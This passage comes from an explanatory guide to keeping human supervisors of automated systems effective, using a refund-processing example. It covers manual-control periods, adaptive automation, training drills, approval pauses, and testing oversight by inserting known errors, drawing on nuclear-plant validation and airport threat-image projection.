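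A designer can build checks like this into the display. The refund software could regularly process a few test claims with known answers, and the screen could show delivery dates from the company's records beside the dates the software used. This costs money, because someone has to connect the records to the screen and keep the test claims up to date. Comparing the dates won't reveal an error if both sources copied the same wrong date.

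### Giving the supervisor part of the work

Even with good displays, the supervisor is still only watching. Bainbridge suggested that supervisors control the process by hand for a short time each shift, and a later experiment supports the idea.

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulation similar to the one in the complacency experiment for three 30-minute sessions. The computer monitored the engines, and participants had to notice when it missed a fault. During the first 40 minutes, every group overlooked most of the faults the computer missed. One group then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been doing badly took over. In a third group, the computer monitored the engines throughout.

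After the computer resumed its job, both groups that had used manual control caught significantly more of its failures than before. Manual control took only ten minutes, about a ninth of the total time. However, the experiment did not test whether people kept their skills. It is unclear why manual control helped. People may have learned what a fault looked like, or the change may have reminded them that the engines needed watching. In the earlier experiment, varying the computer's reliability also improved detection, without giving anyone manual control.

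Sharing the work more permanently may also help people take over when automation fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people managed simulated air traffic with different amounts of automated help in detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, those who had been getting less help resolved it faster. This agrees with the lumberjack effect, but like most of the earlier evidence, it comes from a simulation.

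#### One unflagged claim in eight

In the refund shop, a supervisor who checks only flagged claims never sees an ordinary one. Suppose the supervisor also decides one in eight of the unflagged claims, or 27 a shift, without seeing the software's answer, and calls the customer whenever the two answers differ.

If the supervisor detects errors at the same rates as before, this takes about 48 minutes and costs $32. It catches an average of 0.1 wrong payments that nobody would otherwise have examined, which saves $30. The net cost is about $2 a shift, and the supervisor stays familiar with normal claims and has something useful to do between flags. If the shop already pays for that idle time, the practice costs nothing extra.

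The arrangement would backfire if the claims came in a rush at the busiest time of day. In other settings it could be dangerous, because a person working by hand makes mistakes the machine would avoid. A pilot can practise manual flying in calm weather with a colleague watching, but nobody should practise manual control of an emergency shutdown on a running reactor.

#### Do extra tasks restore attention or divert it?

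Earlier sections contain evidence for both views. Drivers who had to look for billboards or red cars did not respond significantly more slowly, but people who had to steer and manage fuel missed faults on the gauges. The most likely explanation is that looking for billboards and red cars kept the drivers' eyes on the road, while steering and managing fuel drew people's eyes away from the gauges.

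Designers should therefore choose extra work that uses the same information as the supervision, such as deciding ordinary refund claims. Answering unrelated emails may keep the supervisor awake and make the job more bearable, but it doesn't use that information.

### Allocation that changes with workload

A fixed period of manual control doesn't adjust to how busy the supervisor is. Adaptive automation is meant to solve this by doing more when the supervisor is overloaded and less when they have time. It can respond to events, the supervisor's performance, or signs of their mental state.

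*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested automation that responded to the operator's performance. Sixteen people supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle during five-minute missions, while answering messages and watching a map for changes. In the fixed condition, the computer always took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the map changes by then.

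| | No automation | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Workload, rated out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

These figures show that help with one task freed people to notice more elsewhere, but not that the benefit came from adapting the help to each person. That can't be determined because the two automated conditions were almost identical. People did so badly on the map that the adaptive system took over in 60 of the 64 missions, at the same moment as the fixed system. In the other four, people worked without help.

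In Johnson's broader review, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. Some of the studies compared adaptive automation with purely manual work, which makes it look better than a comparison with fixed automation would.

#### Help or surprise?

Critics worry that shifting control gives supervisors more to track, since they must know what the machine is doing and which parts of the job are currently the supervisor's. Johnson found that some people came to distrust systems that changed too often or without explanation. A person who expects the machine to step in may also not act when it doesn't.

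The benefit seems to depend on what triggers the change. In Johnson's review, systems that responded to the person's state gave the largest benefits, and those that responded to poor performance gave the smallest and least consistent ones. People may feel punished when a machine takes over after a mistake. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* cites air traffic studies in which people performed better when brain signals controlled how much help they received. But a person's state is hard to measure. The eye-movement program described earlier was right only 56% of the time, and a system relying on such poor information would often shift control at the wrong moment.

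Which work moves between person and computer also matters. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) found that students doing a simplified control task adapted better when the computer took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over analysis or decisions. A person probably has to reconstruct the reasoning behind a decision to resume it halfway through, but can resume gathering information by looking at the next item.

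Suppose the refund shop's software starts deciding flagged claims by itself whenever more than six are waiting. A wave of false delivery dates would fill the queue, and the software would then take over exactly when its information was wrong. A high workload often means that something unusual is happening, so a designer should check whether the machine can be trusted in those conditions. In this case it would be safer to call a second person.

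#### Letting the supervisor choose

The supervisor can instead decide when the machine does more, so the change isn't a surprise. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the level of automation. When the system changed the level in response to their performance, they sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

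Deciding when to use automation takes effort, which an overloaded supervisor may not be able to spare. A bored supervisor may leave everything on automatic and miss the practice that manual work provides. One compromise is for the machine to offer help and wait for an answer, while the employer sets a minimum amount of manual work. The system still needs other protections against harm, because an overwhelmed supervisor may not see the offer.

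### Practice, rotation and deliberate pauses

Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to practise on the real system, so supervisors have to practise them in a simulator. The crew of Air France 447 had practised flying with unreliable speed readings, yet did not recognise the problem when it happened. An exercise announced as "unreliable speed" trains people to carry out the procedure but not to recognise when they need it. Trainers should therefore sometimes start an exercise without naming the fault, and include false alarms and faults that look alike.

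The refund shop could make a simulator from an old shift's claims by altering the delivery dates. A two-hour exercise every month would cost $960 a year. The supervisor meets real wrong dates about 2.2 times a year, and each hour of delay in noticing them costs $1,500. The exercises would therefore pay for themselves if they led the supervisor to notice about 17 minutes sooner each time, which the shop could measure.

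Practice needs feedback, because people who miss a fault often don't know it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed before giving them three more. The share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they didn't check more often. Everyone received the feedback, so ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants remained just as confident when they were wrong.

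The effect of one reminder may not last long. When a hidden fault came straight after an obvious one, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults. When one correct program came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly. If alertness does fade quickly, short, frequent exercises should work better than an annual training day.

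In this study, experienced Python programmers fixed more faults than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. The study therefore offers no evidence that using agents is enough practice by itself. Mitchell and colleagues worry that supervisors lose the knowledge that supervision requires, and these results suggest that employers should maintain people's knowledge of the subject itself.

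Shorter watches and rotation are meant to limit the vigilance decrement, but each new supervisor has to build a mental model of the situation. If that takes 15 minutes, they spend half of every 30-minute watch without fully understanding what is happening. Rotation therefore suits jobs where each signal can be judged on its own, such as checking separate images, better than jobs where the supervisor has to follow a developing situation. Two people who sit together and swap roles can reduce this problem, because the one taking over has already seen and heard what is happening.

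A deliberate pause before approval is meant to interrupt automatic clicking. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which people skimmed when there was too little of this friction and found it a needless burden when there was too much. If an agent made 500 tool calls and each required a ten-second pause, its supervisor would wait 83 minutes. If four of those calls were irreversible and only they required the pause, the wait would be 40 seconds.

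People who are made to wait may look at their phones instead of thinking. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the figures don't show that making people wait would have helped. A pause is more likely to work if the supervisor has to use it for something that requires reading the request, such as typing the name of the file the agent will delete.

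OpenAI tried a related idea with its Operator agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" that requires active supervision when the agent uses sensitive sites such as email. This can stop people from leaving the agent alone on such sites, but it can't make them understand what they see.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

A manager who knows how a supervisor is failing can choose a remedy for that problem, but should watch for the way that remedy might backfire.

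| Symptom | Remedy to try first | Strength of the evidence | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| There isn't enough time to take over | An automatic safe state, or a delay that makes actions reversible | Strong where the timings are known | The machine stops when stopping is dangerous |
| Approves requests without reading them | Firm limits, with requests only for irreversible actions | Strong that constant requests fail, moderate for this remedy | Rules that say "ask" just postpone the decision |
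| Ignores alarms | Fewer alarms, with the evidence attached | Strong for the arithmetic, weaker for the effect on people | Silence looks like proof that all is well |
| Believes a machine's false report | Independent evidence and tests with known answers | Strong that reports mislead, limited for the remedy | Both sources contain the same error |
| Accepts wrong answers with more confidence after reading an explanation | A display of requirements linked to outside evidence | Weak, from one small trial without a gain in errors caught | Ticks and summaries increase false confidence |
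| Misses machine failures while busy with other tasks | Short periods of manual control | Moderate, from simulator experiments | Manual work arrives at a busy moment |
| Becomes overloaded in a surge | A second person, or automation that takes over simple work | Moderate for lower workload, disputed for the value of adapting | The machine takes over when its data are wrong |
| Becomes bored in quiet periods | Useful work with the same information, or rotation | Indirect | The new task or the handover draws attention away |
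| Doesn't recognise rare failures | Frequent unannounced exercises with feedback | Suggestive, from a study without a comparison group | People learn the exercise and not the failure |
| Loses manual skill | Regular manual work or simulator practice | Plausible, but Johnson found no study of adaptive automation that measured long-term skill | Practice on the real system causes errors |

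## Testing whether the supervision works

A manager who has chosen a remedy still needs to find out whether the supervisor now catches more failures. Many organisations check easier things instead, such as whether they have appointed a supervisor, how many approvals the supervisor has logged, and how often the supervisor overrides the machine.

### Why a name, a log and an override rate prove little

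Appointing a supervisor does not show that the supervision works. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that having people in the role can create an illusion of control, and that those people may be blamed for failures they had no power to prevent.

A log of approvals shows that the supervisor clicked, but not that they read anything. The override rate is ambiguous too. As Baum and Laux point out, a supervisor on the loop who watches carefully and rightly does nothing leaves the machine's output unchanged, as does one who has fallen asleep.

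A supervisor can have the right override rate and still miss most errors. The refund software makes two errors in the 240 claims it handles each shift, so a perfect supervisor who checked every claim would override 0.8% of its decisions. A supervisor who overrode two decisions at random each shift would have the same override rate, but would catch only about one error every 60 shifts.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether a company meets the EU's oversight rules. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for example, whether the supervisor has had training, knows that people tend to trust machines too much, and has a stop button. Or researchers can have supervisors monitor the system for a set time and measure whether they detect errors and step in correctly.

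A checklist costs little, but a company can tick every item and still have a supervisor who misses most errors. The supervisor in Tempe, for example, had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a rule against using her phone. Tests provide much better evidence, but they cost more, require people with research skills, and may not apply to a different workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding a test if the results are unclear. But poor supervision can still clearly pass a checklist, so if a missed failure could do serious harm, the company should run the test anyway.

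Some requirements are hard to test. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. The refund shop can usually find out whether a parcel arrived, but people may never agree on which of a hiring system's decisions were errors.

### Planning realistic shifts

NUREG-0711, the NRC's review model for reactor designs, describes a well-developed test called integrated system validation. Crews work through realistic scenarios on a simulator to check whether the people, equipment, software and procedures can together run the plant safely.

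The designer first has to decide which failures the supervisor must catch and what counts as success. For a refund supervisor who checks every claim, the plan might look like this:

| Failure | How the test creates it | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong refund | A believable error appears at a random time | The supervisor objects before the shop pays |
| Wrong delivery dates | One company's dates become false after six quiet hours | The supervisor pauses payments within an hour |
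| A hidden change of rules | The software switches to its holiday rules | The supervisor notices within the shift |
| A crash | The software stops | The supervisor gets urgent claims moving by hand within 15 minutes |

The one-hour limit comes from the manager's decision to accept a loss of no more than about $1,500. The NRC also allows designers to base a limit on the performance of earlier systems or on expert judgment, as long as they explain their choice.

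The NRC warns designers not to fill the test with scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to run, or that closely match the written procedures. One of its harder examples is a leak from the reactor's cooling water into the steam system when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed. The crew has to diagnose the leak from slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes.

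The scenarios should also include sudden changes in workload, such as a burst of signals after a quiet period or a sharp drop in demand after a long busy one. The refund shop needs to simulate whole shifts, because a one-hour test can't show how six quiet hours affect attention. It also can't simply borrow a detection rate from published research. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most controlled studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of performance.

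To keep the test unbiased, the NRC wants it run by people who had no part in the design. The participants should resemble the real staff, not a hand-picked crew, and should have the normal training but no practice in the chosen scenarios. A trial run beforehand should use different participants.

Participants may still try harder because someone is watching, or behave as they think the testers want. Testers can also give hints without meaning to. Standard instructions reduce these problems, and *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) covers them in more detail. The NRC also expects designers to allow a margin of error, since performance may vary more in real use than in the test. It also expects them to record what the test left out. For example, a simulated refund shift without impatient customers leaves out a strong reason to approve claims quickly.

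### Measuring detection, objections, time and outcome

The shop should measure the share of errors the supervisor catches, the share of correct decisions they question, how long they take to act correctly, and what finally happens to the claims.

The share of errors a supervisor catches means little unless the test also measures how often they object to correct work, because a supervisor who objected to everything would catch every error. Together, the two rates also help distinguish a supervisor who can't recognise errors from one who is reluctant to object.

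As in the takeover calculation, the shop should measure the time from the start of the failure until harm is no longer possible, and look at the slowest times as well as the average. It should also follow each claim to the end, because a supervisor can detect an error and still make things worse. For example, if the software offers a customer an $80 refund instead of the correct $60, a supervisor who refuses the refund altogether replaces a $20 error with a $60 one.

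The shop can use the final outcome to compare how well the supervisor and software do together with how well each does alone. In the earlier example, the software alone makes two errors a shift and the supervisor alone would make about 12, but calling customers to settle their disagreements leaves only 0.4. The shop can estimate the supervisor's own error rate by having them decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's answers.

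This comparison can show that adding a person or a machine has not helped. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Gaube and colleagues describe three standards: detecting the machine's errors, taking over safely when it fails, and, most demanding, the person and machine doing better together than either could alone. The standard should depend on the supervisor's job, since someone who only restarts crashed software doesn't need to be good at judging refunds.

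When a supervisor fails, the shop can use Gaube and colleagues' conditions for successful oversight to look for the reason. It can check whether the right information was available, whether the supervisor noticed it and interpreted it correctly, whether they had the skill and authority to act, and whether there was a workable action to take. A supervisor who saw the false dates but didn't dare pause every payment needs a different remedy from one who never saw them.

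### What awareness and workload measures miss

The NRC distinguishes pass/fail measures from diagnostic measures, which help explain the result. Measures of situation awareness and workload are most useful for diagnosis.

A situation awareness probe is a question about what is happening, what it means or what will happen next. In a method Endsley developed, the tester freezes a simulation without warning, hides the screens and asks several such questions. A refund supervisor might have to say how many claims are waiting, why the last three flags came up, and whether the queue will clear before the shift ends. The tester compares the answers with the simulator's records. In another method, the screens stay visible and the tester measures how quickly the person answers.

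Both methods can change what they measure. Asking about delivery dates may prompt the supervisor to check them, and freezing the simulation interrupts the quiet stretch that the test is meant to reproduce. The questions must concern the present situation, not general knowledge of the job. Even then, a supervisor can answer every question correctly and still fail to act.

The NASA Task Load Index measures how demanding a job felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed, usually on scales from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs to show which matter most, and those choices set each scale's weight. Many researchers skip that step and take a simple average.

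A low score may mean that the job was comfortable or that it gave people too little to do. If people rate the job only after the shift, their ratings may also depend on which parts they remember best.

As with the flight described earlier, an average can hide both quiet stretches and peaks. If a supervisor rates workload every half hour and gives 15 ratings of 10 and one of 90, the average is 15, the same as if every rating had been 15. But the supervisor was underloaded for seven and a half hours and overloaded for half an hour.

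The shop should therefore report the longest quiet stretch and the highest peak as well as the average. Frequent questionnaires would break up the quiet stretches, so the shop's software could instead record how many claims are waiting and how long ago the supervisor last did anything. The NRC wants designers to compare related measures and find the cause of any discrepancy.

### How many errors to insert

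Suppose the shop wants to show that a supervisor catches at least 90% of a certain kind of error. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching all of 29 inserted errors would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7%. The chance would be even smaller at a lower rate. Catching all 29 therefore supports a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 errors, the chance would be 5.2%, slightly above the usual 5% limit.

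NASA uses the same number when it tests inspection methods for critical spacecraft parts. According to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), the test requires at least 29 specimens with flaws of the target size, plus flawless ones to measure false alarms. The guidebook offers a way to use fewer specimens, but only when the instrument gives a measured signal instead of a yes or no.

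The shop could also allow a few misses if it inserted more errors. The table assumes two inserted errors a shift.

| Misses allowed | Inserted errors needed | Shifts | Chance that a supervisor who catches 95% will pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 15 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 23 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 31 | 41% |

A supervisor who catches 95% of errors will usually fail the 29-error test, so failing it is weak evidence that a supervisor catches fewer than 90%. The shop must also choose the number of errors beforehand. If it started with 29 and extended the test to 46 whenever the supervisor missed one, the chance of passing someone with a true rate of 90% would rise from 4.7% to about 7%.

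The right target may be lower or higher than 90%. On the shop's earlier figures, checking every claim was worthwhile if the supervisor caught more than two thirds of the errors. Catching 24 of 29 is enough to support that catch rate with 95% confidence. A target of 99% would require catching 299 out of 299, which would take 150 shifts. If even one missed failure in a hundred would be unacceptable, the designer should look for a stronger safeguard instead of extending the test.

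The calculation assumes that the inserted errors are equally hard to catch and that missing one doesn't affect the chance of missing another. Neither is quite true in practice. For example, a tired supervisor may miss both errors in one shift. The result also applies only to the kind of error tested. According to AFGROW, an engineering site about crack growth, the US Air Force prefers to estimate how detection changes with crack size. The shop could similarly test errors ranging from obvious to subtle.

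False objections are much easier to measure, because the supervisor sees about 3,570 correct decisions during 15 shifts and the call that follows each objection shows whether it was justified.

Simulated takeovers are slower and more expensive to test. Running 29 full shifts with wrong delivery dates would cost $9,280 in the supervisor's time alone. The shop might reasonably run fewer shifts and accept weaker evidence, but it should then say how weak the evidence is.

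### What airports have learned from fake threats

Airports have inserted faults into real work for many years. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and record whether the screener notices. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the screener immediately gets a message saying whether they caught or missed the fake item.

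Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions at one European airport. The 728 screeners knew the airport was monitoring them, and fake items appeared in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

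Screeners who caught more fake items were also more likely to catch the real ones, so the insertions did measure a relevant skill. But the screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. The refund shop should likewise expect its inserted errors to overstate how many real errors are caught, and should check the result against real errors that come to light later.

Some fake items may be too easy to recognise as fakes. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes fakes that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or that lay at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. A fake refund claim from a customer with no order history would have the same problem. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught more and more of the fakes over the four years. They may have become better at spotting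 threats, but they may also have learned to recognise the pictures, so the shop should keep replacing its test claims.

#### Keeping rare faults rare

Inserting fake errors also makes errors more common. With two real errors and two fake ones, a refund supervisor encounters about one error in every 60 claims instead of one in 120. People tend to be worse at detecting rare targets, so the supervisor may do better during the test than afterwards.

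The shop could insert one error every four shifts, which would increase the number of errors by only an eighth. But inserting 29 errors would then take 116 shifts, more than half a working year, and the software might change in the meantime. Splitting the errors among five supervisors would be quicker but would reveal little about each of them. If a supervisor caught six out of six, the shop could be 95% confident only that the supervisor's detection rate is at least about 60%.

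The shop would do better to keep inserting errors at the same rate after the test, so that the job stays like the one it tested. This would cost about $2 a shift in checking time. Airports add fake threats partly because more frequent threats and regular feedback may keep screeners attentive.

#### Testing people during live work

An inserted fault must not hurt anyone if the supervisor misses it. The shop has to make sure that a fake claim can't be paid, even if the supervisor approves it. When an airport screener catches a fake item, they examine the bag again without it, in case there is a real threat inside.

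Some systems are too dangerous to test live, because an operator's response to a staged fault could cause harm. For example, an air defence crew might fire at a fake missile and hit a real aircraft. Such systems should be tested in a simulator.

Supervisors should know that tests take place and how their employer will use the results, but not when the next test will be. Knowing about the tests may make them more alert, but secret tests could destroy their trust in the manager. If they object to a fake claim, the shop should tell them straight away that it was a test, so they don't waste time trying to call a customer who doesn't exist.

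Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead screeners, because those who meet only fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once they learn it contained no fake item. They therefore recommend continuing the covert tests. In the shop, a message that a claim isn't a test should also remind the supervisor to investigate it.

Managers should be careful about punishing people for poor results. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, meaning that real differences between people account for at least 80% of the variation in scores. Reaching that level at the airport they studied took an average of 214 insertions per screener, so 29 would be far too few to rank refund supervisors. Penalties for missed errors could also encourage supervisors to object to everything.

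### Signs of decay after launch

Supervision can get worse after it passes a test. The NRC doesn't expect plants to keep repeating the whole validation, but it wants them to track people's performance and correct a decline before it compromises safety. They should also find out whether each failure is isolated or has a cause that could affect other staff. The refund shop could watch for these signs:

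| Sign | Possible problem | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor catches fewer inserted errors | Attention or knowledge is fading | The test claims have become harder |
| The supervisor catches nearly all inserted errors, but more real ones come to light later | The supervisor recognises the tests | The software has started making a new kind of error |
| Reviews get shorter | The supervisor is skimming | Claims have become simpler |
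| Objections become rarer | The supervisor approves without reading | The software has improved |
| Claims wait longer before anyone opens them | The supervisor is overloaded or disengaged | Several claims arrived together |
| Simulated takeovers take longer | Skills are fading | The screens have changed |

Some of these signs are hard to interpret because they rest on small numbers. If the shop inserts one error a shift, a supervisor who works 18 shifts a month and catches 80% of errors will catch 14 or 15 in an average month, but 12 or fewer in about 13% of months by chance alone. One bad month therefore doesn't prove that the supervisor is getting worse, though it is a reason to check the other signs.

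*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the supervisor agreed with the machine. In the refund shop, such an audit is a poor way to measure how well the supervisor catches errors. If the supervisor still caught 80% of them, a second person checking 20 approvals a week would find only about two missed errors a year. But the second person could tell much sooner whether the supervisor had opened the photographs and recorded a sensible reason for approving.

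The shop should repeat the relevant tests after any change that could affect the supervision, such as new software, different displays or a new supervisor. If the software's error rate halves, for example, the supervisor may start to miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even though the supervisor's duties haven't changed.
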